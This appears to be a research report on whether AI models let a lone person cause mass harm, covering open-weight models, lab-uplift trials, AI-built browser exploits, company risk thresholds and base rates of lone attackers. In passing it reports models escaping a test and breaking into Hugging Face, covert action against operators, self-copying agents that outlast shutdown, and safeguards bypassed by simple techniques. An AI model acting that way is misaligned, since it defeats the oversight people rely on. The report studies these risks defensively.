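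All of these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and Epoch suggests that their developers may tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Amazon (2026) published an example when it launched its open model Ergo. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On programming tasks that Amazon had kept out of its own training data, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3. Amazon had an interest in the result, because Ergo beat every other open model on Amazon's private tasks.

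AI companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so the gap between laboratories and the public is larger than it appears from the public record. This doesn't weaken the models a lone developer can download, and he can wait for better ones. If downloadable models stay several months behind hosted ones, he will be able to download something close to today's best hosted models before the end of 2027.

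### What one person can run at home

The best open models are too large for a home computer. For a model to run quickly, its weights, also called parameters, have to fit in the graphics card's memory along with the text it is processing. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best gaming card, which cost less than $2,500 and had 32 gigabytes of memory, could hold a compressed model of about 40 billion parameters. Models that fit on such a card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

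Here too the real delay may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Models that reason at length before answering also use more memory while running, which leaves less room for the weights. Someone could fit a larger model by compressing it further or keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, with some loss of quality or speed.

The largest open models far exceed this limit. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Park's *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (2026). These counts are about 27 and 70 times what the gaming card could hold. Even at Epoch's assumed compression of roughly half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 19 such cards for Ergo and 48 for Kimi K3. Fine-tuning usually takes more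 memory than running the model.

An individual who wants to run the strongest open models therefore usually has to rent data-centre computers. Renting is affordable for short periods, and each use can be cheap. In Amazon's tests, Ergo attempted a typical programming task in about 14 minutes for $1.41, while Kimi K3.1 Pro took 22 minutes and cost $1.58. But a rental company has a customer account and a payment record, so the person loses some of the privacy that makes an open model attractive to a criminal.

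*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that small open models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, accounted for about 75 per cent of the downloads it tracked, although automated software inflates their figures. Many uncensored models are also small. In the 10a Labs study, 41 per cent had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs easily on a gaming card or a laptop.

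## How capable must AI be before one person can cause mass harm?

The capability needed depends on the kind of attack, because a lone attacker faces different obstacles in each field. A biological attack requires materials and laboratory skill as well as knowledge, and in a large trial, AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory work. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so a model can do much of the work itself. In October 2026, researchers reported that an open-weight model could break into a popular web browser for about $1,000 each time. AI agents are also reducing the need for other people's labour on large projects, which used to limit what one person could do.

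### How researchers measure uplift

To measure uplift directly, researchers run a randomised trial in which one group gets an AI model and another works with ordinary tools. The risk ratio is the share of people who succeed with the model divided by the share who succeed without it. A risk ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 30 to 60 per cent or from one in a million to two in a million, so the underlying rates matter too.

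Trials are slow, and a model may be out of date by the time the results appear, so companies also use test questions and expert opinion. For its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and then rate how much it had helped on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. A 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it gave rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. These ratings are quick to collect, but there is no comparison group, so each expert has to guess what a person could have done without the model.

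It is also hard to estimate uplift on a whole attack from uplift on one task. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of managing each. His chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. If AI makes one step certain, his chance rises to about 6 per cent. If AI instead raises his chance on every step to 70 per cent, it rises to about 17 per cent. But if he can't do one of the steps at all, he will fail however much help he gets with the other four, so it is most useful to know which step still stops him.

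### Biology

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

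The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

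The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In a task that involved growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers broke four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group succeeded.

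Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated risk ratio for a typical task was about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A tenfold gain from these AI models therefore looks very unlikely. A modest gain is plausible, and there may be no gain at all.

The tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore far from proof that AI had no effect.

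The models helped little, even though they had done well on written biology tests. One possible reason is that they often gave wrong answers on one of the more technical tasks, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Some people made little use of the models' abilities, with 40 per cent of the AI group never uploading an image, but heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

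The novices in the trial had some advantages over a lone attacker. Hong and colleagues gave them an equipped laboratory and the materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study the subject between sessions, and they had only eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker might spend years. The models tested are also more than a year old.

Anthropic has tested newer models, but mostly on planning. The biology experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert in either group gave it a 4. The model also passed Anthropic's threshold for notable ability on two long, computer-based virology tasks.

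In another exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. This suggests that AI can now supply much of the specialist knowledge a general biologist lacks.

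AI may not be able to do the same for someone who knows no biology. Anthropic found that the model's first plans were too optimistic, that some of its figures were guesses, and that users who knew the subject were more likely to catch the errors. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a harmful agent with the model, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. A novice working alone has nobody to catch such mistakes and would still have to do the laboratory work. Hands-on skill and materials are probably now bigger obstacles for him than knowledge.

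### Hacking

A hacker needs no laboratory, and software is free to copy. Most people used to be unable to hack because they lacked the expertise to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into it.

Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before the updates reach users. In between, an attacker who works out what a fix repairs can use the flaw against people who don't have the update yet. According to Anthropic, this step used to depend on scarce experts in reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works from the finished product. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. But Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so an ordinary criminal could not just sign up for it.

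In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could do the same. They gave GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, up to 48 hours to attack each new version of Firefox, using only information that was public when the version came out. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who opened the attacker's web page, even if they didn't click on anything.

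The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials. It also spent around $100,000 trying to break into Google's Chrome browser without success, although the researchers think better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The attacks on the latest versions of Firefox depended partly on a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder.

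*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers, who described the work as a security exercise, and a real attacker could do the same. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the exact success rate matters little for an open-weight model because a person who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

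One person with modest savings can therefore threaten a browser with 200 million users, which would once have taken a rare specialist. But an exploit is only one part of an attack. The attacker still has to get people to visit the page before their browsers update, use what he steals and avoid being traced. Firefox now ships updates every week, so each exploit works only for a short time. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws first, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side will gain more.

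Killing many people by hacking is also very different from stealing from them, because it would usually require disrupting physical systems such as hospitals or power supplies, where staff, backups and safety equipment may limit the damage. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand what they already do, rather than from beginners. The Firefox experiment weakens the case for that view, because the model supplied expertise as well as labour. But the experiment stopped at a single user's computer, so it does not refute the view.

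### Agents that replace a team

Until recently, anyone planning something large had to recruit help. Helpers cost money, make mistakes and can go to the police. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, gives a lone attacker extra labour without adding another person who knows about the plan. This labour is also cheap. Amazon reported a price of about $1.50 per programming task for strong open models, so a thousand tasks would cost around $1,500.

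Attackers have started to use agents in this way. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But many agents are not equivalent to many experts, because agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, and none can handle laboratory equipment unless someone connects them to a robot.

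An agent that could do the work of an AI researcher would remove another barrier, the machine learning expertise currently needed to add a dangerous skill to an open model. A person with little expertise could ask the agent to collect data, run experiments and improve the model. He would still have to pay for the chips, so this would help a rich novice more than a poor one.

Evaluators study this ability mainly because of what it could do inside AI companies. Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the pace of its own progress for a sustained period, and whether a model could replace its research scientists and engineers. It answered no to both for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, gives the same answer and notes that outside testing was consistent with it. METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, did part of that testing.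 It had ten business days with Opus 5.5 and used five difficult tasks, including one on training a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

These judgments are becoming harder to defend. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) cites a METR estimate from early November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly up to three times. He thinks Anthropic should have ruled that Claude Mythos 5.2, its November model, had crossed the threshold.

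The speed of research at Anthropic is a poor guide to what a lone developer could do with AI. Anthropic has enormous computing power and expert staff who choose the problems and check the results. An individual with neither would benefit only from an agent that could do the work without expert direction, and a model can make experts much faster long before it can replace them.

An agent that could keep operating without its maker would be worse still, because arresting him would not end the attack. To last, it would have to obtain money and computing power, keep copies of itself running and recover when somebody shut one down. The OpenAI models that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face had part of this ability, but OpenAI was running them and could turn them off.

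The evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 do not settle whether a current model could manage the rest. METR examined the speed of AI research. Anthropic examined automated research and whether a trusted system with extensive access might secretly act against its operators. It found Mythos 5.1 somewhat better at covert action than earlier models, but did not think this raised the overall risk. Covert action would help an agent survive, but the agent would still need money for computers every month.

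### What the companies count as dangerous

AI companies turn these worries into capability thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known kinds of weapon and people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 covers new kinds of weapon and well-funded teams. OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology, as Wallace and colleagues described it in 2025, is close to CB-1. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to an attacker's resources rather than their training.

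| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Defined by help to novices or individuals? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic | Yes |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop and use a new kind of weapon | No |
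| Anthropic, automated research | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | No |
| OpenAI, "high" in biology (2025) | Give novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm (2025) | Give attackers with low to medium resources help that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Partly |

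CB-1 fits the lone malicious developer best, and Anthropic treats its recent models, including Opus 5.5, as having reached it. This is more a precaution than a finding. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident either way. OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT Agent as "high" in biology in 2025. These decisions are compatible with the laboratory trial's weak results, because a company can take precautions before anyone has shown that a novice would succeed.

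According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has committed to keeping at least the protections it calls ASL-3 for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. For models treated as CB-1, these protections include real-time conversation filters, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence, from a planning exercise in which graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the plans without the model, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. The model therefore saved experts a lot of time but did not replace the best of them.

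The wording of CB-2 is also in dispute. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 so that it would "better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help someone develop a weapon. For example, a model might find a simpler method that needs no scarce expert. In that case, a threshold written for well-funded teams could fail to cover the danger from individuals.

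### Could the tests miss a sudden change?

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but doubts the method used to decide this. Each model scores a little higher than the last, Anthropic rules that the increase is not enough, and it is unclear what score would be high enough. He expects that somebody will one day find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

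When one missing step makes an attack fail, improving the other steps doesn't change the outcome. A new model, or a new tool added to an old one, can then make the whole attack possible at once by supplying that step. Feasibility scores could stay low until shortly before that happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar point about misaligned AI, listing among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

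Anthropic leaves a safety margin. It tests several versions of a model during training, including one without the trained refusals, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. It also adds protections early. For example, it restricted Mythos 5.1's help with sensitive biology research even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its latest model comes in two versions. Fable 5.2 is public and has strong biology and hacking safeguards, while Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and organisations must apply to use it. A person who discovered an unexpected ability in Fable 5.2 would still have to get past its safeguards.

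This is a reasonable answer for a hosted model if the protections work, but they have not always worked. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time.

A margin helps much less with open-weight models, because nobody can add a safeguard to a copy on someone else's computer. Advance warning does help, since closed models usually reach a given ability some months before open-weight ones. Anthropic used this delay when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months of that model's announcement, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities to build complete exploits. Software companies can fix many flaws in five months, but developing, testing and producing a vaccine for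 a whole population would normally take much longer, so the same warning would help far less against a biological attack.

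## How many people have both the skill and the wish to do it?

Probably very few people have both, though nobody can count them. Lone attackers of any kind are rare, and most people who have sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had little relevant skill. The worry is that AI will give the skill to so many people that a few of them will also have the wish. So far, groups and states have combined skill and wish far more often than individuals have.

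### Why rare intent could still be dangerous

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, out of hatred, revenge, greed or delusion, or just to see what happened. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

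The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions from a single release, he would expect someone to succeed within a few years. He leaves open whether future inventions will ever make the world this vulnerable.

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about widespread access works the same way. Here, *p* is only the chance that a capable person tries in a given year. If *N* capable people decide independently, the chance that they all refrain is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The figures in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured *p*.

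| Capable people | Chance that each tries in a year | At least one attempt in a year | At least one attempt in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 10% | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10% |

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same reasoning to estimate how long a civilisation will last. If *E* people are able to end it, and each has a yearly chance *P* of doing so, its chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). Its median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years.

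Sotos roughly estimated *E* by searching PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. Almost 180,000 people had written five or more. He accepts that far fewer were engineering organisms, but thinks a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the means to end civilisation. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so each year, civilisation's median survival time would be about 700 years, and the risk would reach 1 per cent within ten years. With a million capable people, *P* would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk under 1 per cent for a decade.

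The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that such a weapon is possible. Sotos assumes that the weapon never fails once somebody triggers it, and his values for *P* are guesses.

### An estimate for engineered epidemics

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to base the numbers on evidence. He considers one kind of attack, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He divides people into three groups by training and estimates how many in each could make a virus in a laboratory and how many of those would try. He then repeats the estimates for a future AI that enables another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps plan the attack.

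| Group | People | Able to make a virus, now → with such an AI | Would try in a year, per million, now → with such an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Science and technology graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack now, excluding those the authorities would catch or stop, and that this AI would raise the number to 981,000. If nobody added new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, though the second figure could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were lower, at 0.1 and 0.6 per cent.

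These estimates describe a possible future AI. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, mid-2025 models did not significantly help novices, so there was little sign then of a gain as large as the one Righetti assumes.

### How rare is the wish to kill?

Records of past attackers give some idea of *p*. Gill, Corner and colleagues, in *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, used British police files on 49 people, including some isolated pairs, who carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism in the UK between 1995 and 2015. In a population of about 60 million, that is roughly one person in 25 million a year.

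Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, compared 68 American lone-actor terrorists from 1990 to 2016 with 115 people who had killed at least four victims alone between 1990 and 2014. Together, the two groups amount to about one American in 40 million a year. Neither group includes everyone, since some plotters are never found. Even if the true rate were ten times as high, it would be well below one in a million.

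At the British rate, a million capable people would produce about one attempt every 25 years. Almost anyone can get a knife or a car, so a lack of weapons doesn't explain why lone attacks are so rare. But a much more powerful weapon might attract people who would never bother with a knife, such as Bostrom's extortionists.

Few of these attackers want to kill everyone. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) imagines that every citizen has a button that would destroy humanity. Anyone who pressed it would have to want everyone to die, themselves included, which rules out most states and political terrorists. Torres worries most about the number of people with private grudges, and thinks the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would have pressed the button. This is a guess, but they clearly wanted to kill many more people than the 13 they killed. They had hoped to match the Oklahoma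 City bombing, but their largest bombs failed.

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. If a handful means eight, that is one person in a billion, and a million people chosen at random would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. The true number could be much higher. But people with dangerous skills are not a random sample of humanity, so it also matters whether they are more or less likely than others to want to exterminate it.

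### Are skilled people less likely to attack?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". Somebody who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. AI could remove this protection by giving an expert's abilities to a disturbed person who could never have finished the degree. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he suggests that unskilled attackers may have the most to gain from AI.

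The best-known exception is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician who posted and planted homemade bombs because he opposed modern technology. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, he would have been content to destroy civilisation and send humanity back to the Stone Age. He worked alone and, as Amodei notes, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, which shows that a very able person can sustain both the intent and the secrecy for that long. He killed three people. His case also shows how little general ability used to help, since skill in mathematics did not give him a weapon to match his aims. An AI that could teach him another field, or do the work for him, might have made him much more dangerous.

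Amodei's other individual example is the government scientist suspected of the 2001 anthrax letters. Two cases can't establish a correlation, and broader evidence is mixed. Clemmow and colleagues sorted their 183 attackers into stable, criminal and unstable groups. Almost half of the lone-actor terrorists were in the stable group, compared with 19 per cent of the mass murderers, who were more often unstable. But in this sample, the unstable attackers were slightly more likely than the stable ones to have been to university (44 per cent compared with 36 per cent). The researchers relied mostly on public sources and counted missing information as a "no", so the true shares may be higher. Having been to university is also a very weak sign that somebody could engineer a virus.

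Righetti assumes the opposite of Amodei, with biologists 30 times as likely to try to make a virus as people in his least trained group. The two views may be compatible, because biologists could be less violent than average and still be more likely to attempt this particular crime. A biologist who wanted to kill might think of a virus, while most other people would think of a gun.

Among criminal programmers, WormGPT's creator, the Bandai Channel suspect and the French-speaking hacktivist all had some skill, but none is known to have wanted to kill anyone. These cases are too few to say much about malware authors in general, most of whom never come to public attention.

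### Individuals who sought weapons of mass destruction

Terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons is extremely rare, and about three-quarters of it is chemical, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). The most detailed records come from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes 593 attacks and plots with a known or suspected ideological motive from 1990 to 2024. Individuals accounted for 14 per cent of them and formal groups for 64 per cent. In 284 cases, somebody carried out or attempted an attack, and these attacks are known to have killed 546 people.

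Including ordinary crime makes individuals much more prominent. A smaller START database covers 71 criminal cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023, and individuals were responsible for 87 per cent of them. START has also identified 541 people who used or sought these weapons between 1932 and 2024. Of these, 184 acted alone, most with criminal motives such as harming an employer or a particular victim. Only 27 of the 184 had a known ideological motive.

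Twelve of the individuals killed at least five people each, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. A person evidently doesn't need much expertise to kill a dozen people with poison. But none came close to causing an epidemic or killing thousands, and Binder concludes that people who seek CBRN weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. He found that sophisticated biological work was extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders. These conclusions are uncertain because START could not establish the education of 393 of the 541 people.

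Individuals seem to follow through slightly more often than groups. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* reports that in an earlier set of 458 cases from 1990 to 2011, lone actors and small independent cells turned 51 per cent of their plots into attacks, compared with 42 per cent for formal organisations. The lone actors and small cells used cruder weapons, though, and the START researcher Lauren Pinson said they "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares".

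The pattern also varies by ideology. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats from Europe's Garage Extremists* describes far-right CBRN terrorism as mainly the work of lone actors. Binder lists 12 right-wing individuals who acted alone and 44 who belonged to cells or groups. Both accounts may be right, because one group plot can add many names to a database that counts people.

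Experts have overestimated a similar threat before. After the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in the 1990s, several public figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back on those predictions about 25 years later. They were based partly on the idea that technology was putting such weapons within terrorists' reach, and people now make the same argument about AI. But 2017 was the last year in which START recorded more than ten ideological cases.

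### From an attempt to a disaster

A successful attack is less likely than an attempted one. If each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding, the yearly chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*N*. With a million capable people (*N*), a one-in-a-million chance that each tries (*p*), and a 1 per cent chance of success, the yearly chance of at least one attempt is 63 per cent, but the chance of at least one success is only 1 per cent. In Binder's data, only 65 of the 284 attacks are known to have killed anyone. Righetti assumes that about 20 per cent of serious attempts to start an epidemic would succeed, but this figure has no direct precedent because no lone attacker is known to have started one.

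The formula also assumes that people don't affect one another. In practice, people learn most dangerous skills among colleagues, who may notice something and report it. Gill and colleagues found that in 63 per cent of their cases, a bystander had seen some of the preparation. Even lone-actor terrorists are rarely isolated. Clemmow and colleagues found no links to like-minded people or helpers for 16 per cent of the lone-actor terrorists they studied, compared with 60 per cent of the mass murderers. An AI tutor could weaken this check because a person learning at home has no teacher or laboratory partner who might become concerned.

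People can also encourage one another. Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would give many more people the idea. Attempts would then come in clusters, with long quiet periods and some very bad years, so a quiet decade would be less reassuring than the formula implies.

### Malevolent personality traits

If a personality test could identify people with the wish, *p* could be measured instead of guessed. Psychologists have studied four overlapping "dark" traits: Machiavellianism (a habit of manipulating others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that people with very high levels of these traits could do enormous harm with advanced technology. Research links the traits to support for political violence and to extreme risk-taking.

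These traits are a poor guide to who will attack. They lie on a continuum, and mild forms are common. Most tests are interviews or questionnaires, so a clever person can lie. Much of what psychologists know about psychopathy comes from studying prisoners, who are probably more impulsive than the people who avoid getting caught. *Reimagining malevolence* argues that current tests identify the most visibly harmful people and may miss the most harmful. A lone developer who works patiently for a year might score low on impulsiveness, which many psychopathy tests treat as a key feature.

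The tests could also miss people who believe they are doing good. *What is malevolence?* notes that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions, and somebody like Kaczynski may be driven mainly by ideology. Althaus and Baumann worry more about leaders than about loners. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who were responsible for millions of deaths. They concede that the link between such leaders' dark traits and these deaths is only a correlation, that political instability or ideology may matter more, and that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm.

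### Individuals compared with groups and states

Groups have more money, labour and expertise than individuals, and Kallenborn and Ackerman think it is much harder for one person to threaten humanity than for a group. But a group's members usually have to share the motive, and few ideologies call for the end of the world. Aum Shinrikyo had such an ideology and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, yet its attack on the Tokyo underground injured thousands and killed 13. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists of any kind are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term.

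States are few, but they already have the means and don't need unusual motives. Bostrom points out that fear of an enemy's first strike could lead ordinary leaders to start a nuclear war. For example, if each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a 0.1 per cent chance of starting one each year, the combined yearly risk would be about 0.9 per cent. A million capable individuals would pose the same yearly risk of an attempt if each had a chance of about one in 110 million. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, suggests studying both the people who might want a catastrophe and those who would be most responsible if one happened, because the two groups may be quite different.

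Those who worry most about individuals can reply that one success would outweigh any number of failures. Righetti estimates that epidemics started by lone attackers would kill an average of 2,000 people a year even without the future AI, although nobody is known to have died in one. The ideological attacks in START's data killed about 16 people a year. The lack of a past disaster is weak evidence against Righetti's estimate. If the yearly risk were 0.15 per cent, the chance of 35 years without such an epidemic would be 95 per cent. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it would still be 70 per cent.

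The best argument for concentrating on groups and states is that AI helps them too. A well-funded team with the same model as a lone attacker also has laboratories and more people to do the work and catch mistakes. The most serious weapons work in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report came from teams, institutions and people working for them. An individual's main advantage is that he has no accomplices to betray him, and this may matter more if AI agents can do the work of a team.

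Failed plots could help to settle the disagreement. Binder suggests that they may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 CBRN plots, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. The case for worrying about individuals with AI will become much stronger if they start to get past the steps where earlier plotters gave up, especially if they have no scientific training. The sceptics will look right if individuals keep giving up and turning to guns and bombs while teams make the technical progress. START's current data can't show which is happening, because they end in June 2024, before today's most capable models existed.

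## Do lone attackers reveal their plans beforehand?

Many lone attackers reveal something beforehand, though often only their opinions. In two detailed studies of lone-actor terrorists, roughly four in five or more had told others about their extreme views. Estimates of how many revealed an intention to attack range from about a quarter to well over half, mainly because researchers count different things. Some of the most careful attackers gave almost no warning. Nobody appears to have studied this among people who build or alter AI, but a person working alone at a computer probably gives others less to notice.

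### What counts as leakage

Specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a particular person is likely to attack, call this behaviour leakage. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) defines it as communicating to a third party an intent to harm a target. The third party may be a friend, a stranger or anyone who reads a blog, and the attacker may reveal the intent unintentionally. Direct threats to the victim or the police do not count as leakage and can be much rarer. The paper cites two studies covering 58 people who attacked public figures in the United States and Europe, none of whom had directly threatened the target or the police beforehand.

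Attackers also differ in how much they reveal. They may express an extreme view (for example, that a government deserves to fall), say they want to hurt people without saying whom, or disclose a specific plan with a target or date. An extreme view alone is not leakage under Meloy and O'Toole's definition, because it expresses no intent to harm anyone. Some researchers count it anyway, so a high reported rate of leakage may mean little more than that many attackers expressed extreme views.

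### How often attackers reveal their intentions

In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 79 per cent of cases, other people knew about the person's extremist ideology. In 64 per cent, family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58 per cent, somebody knew details of the preparation.

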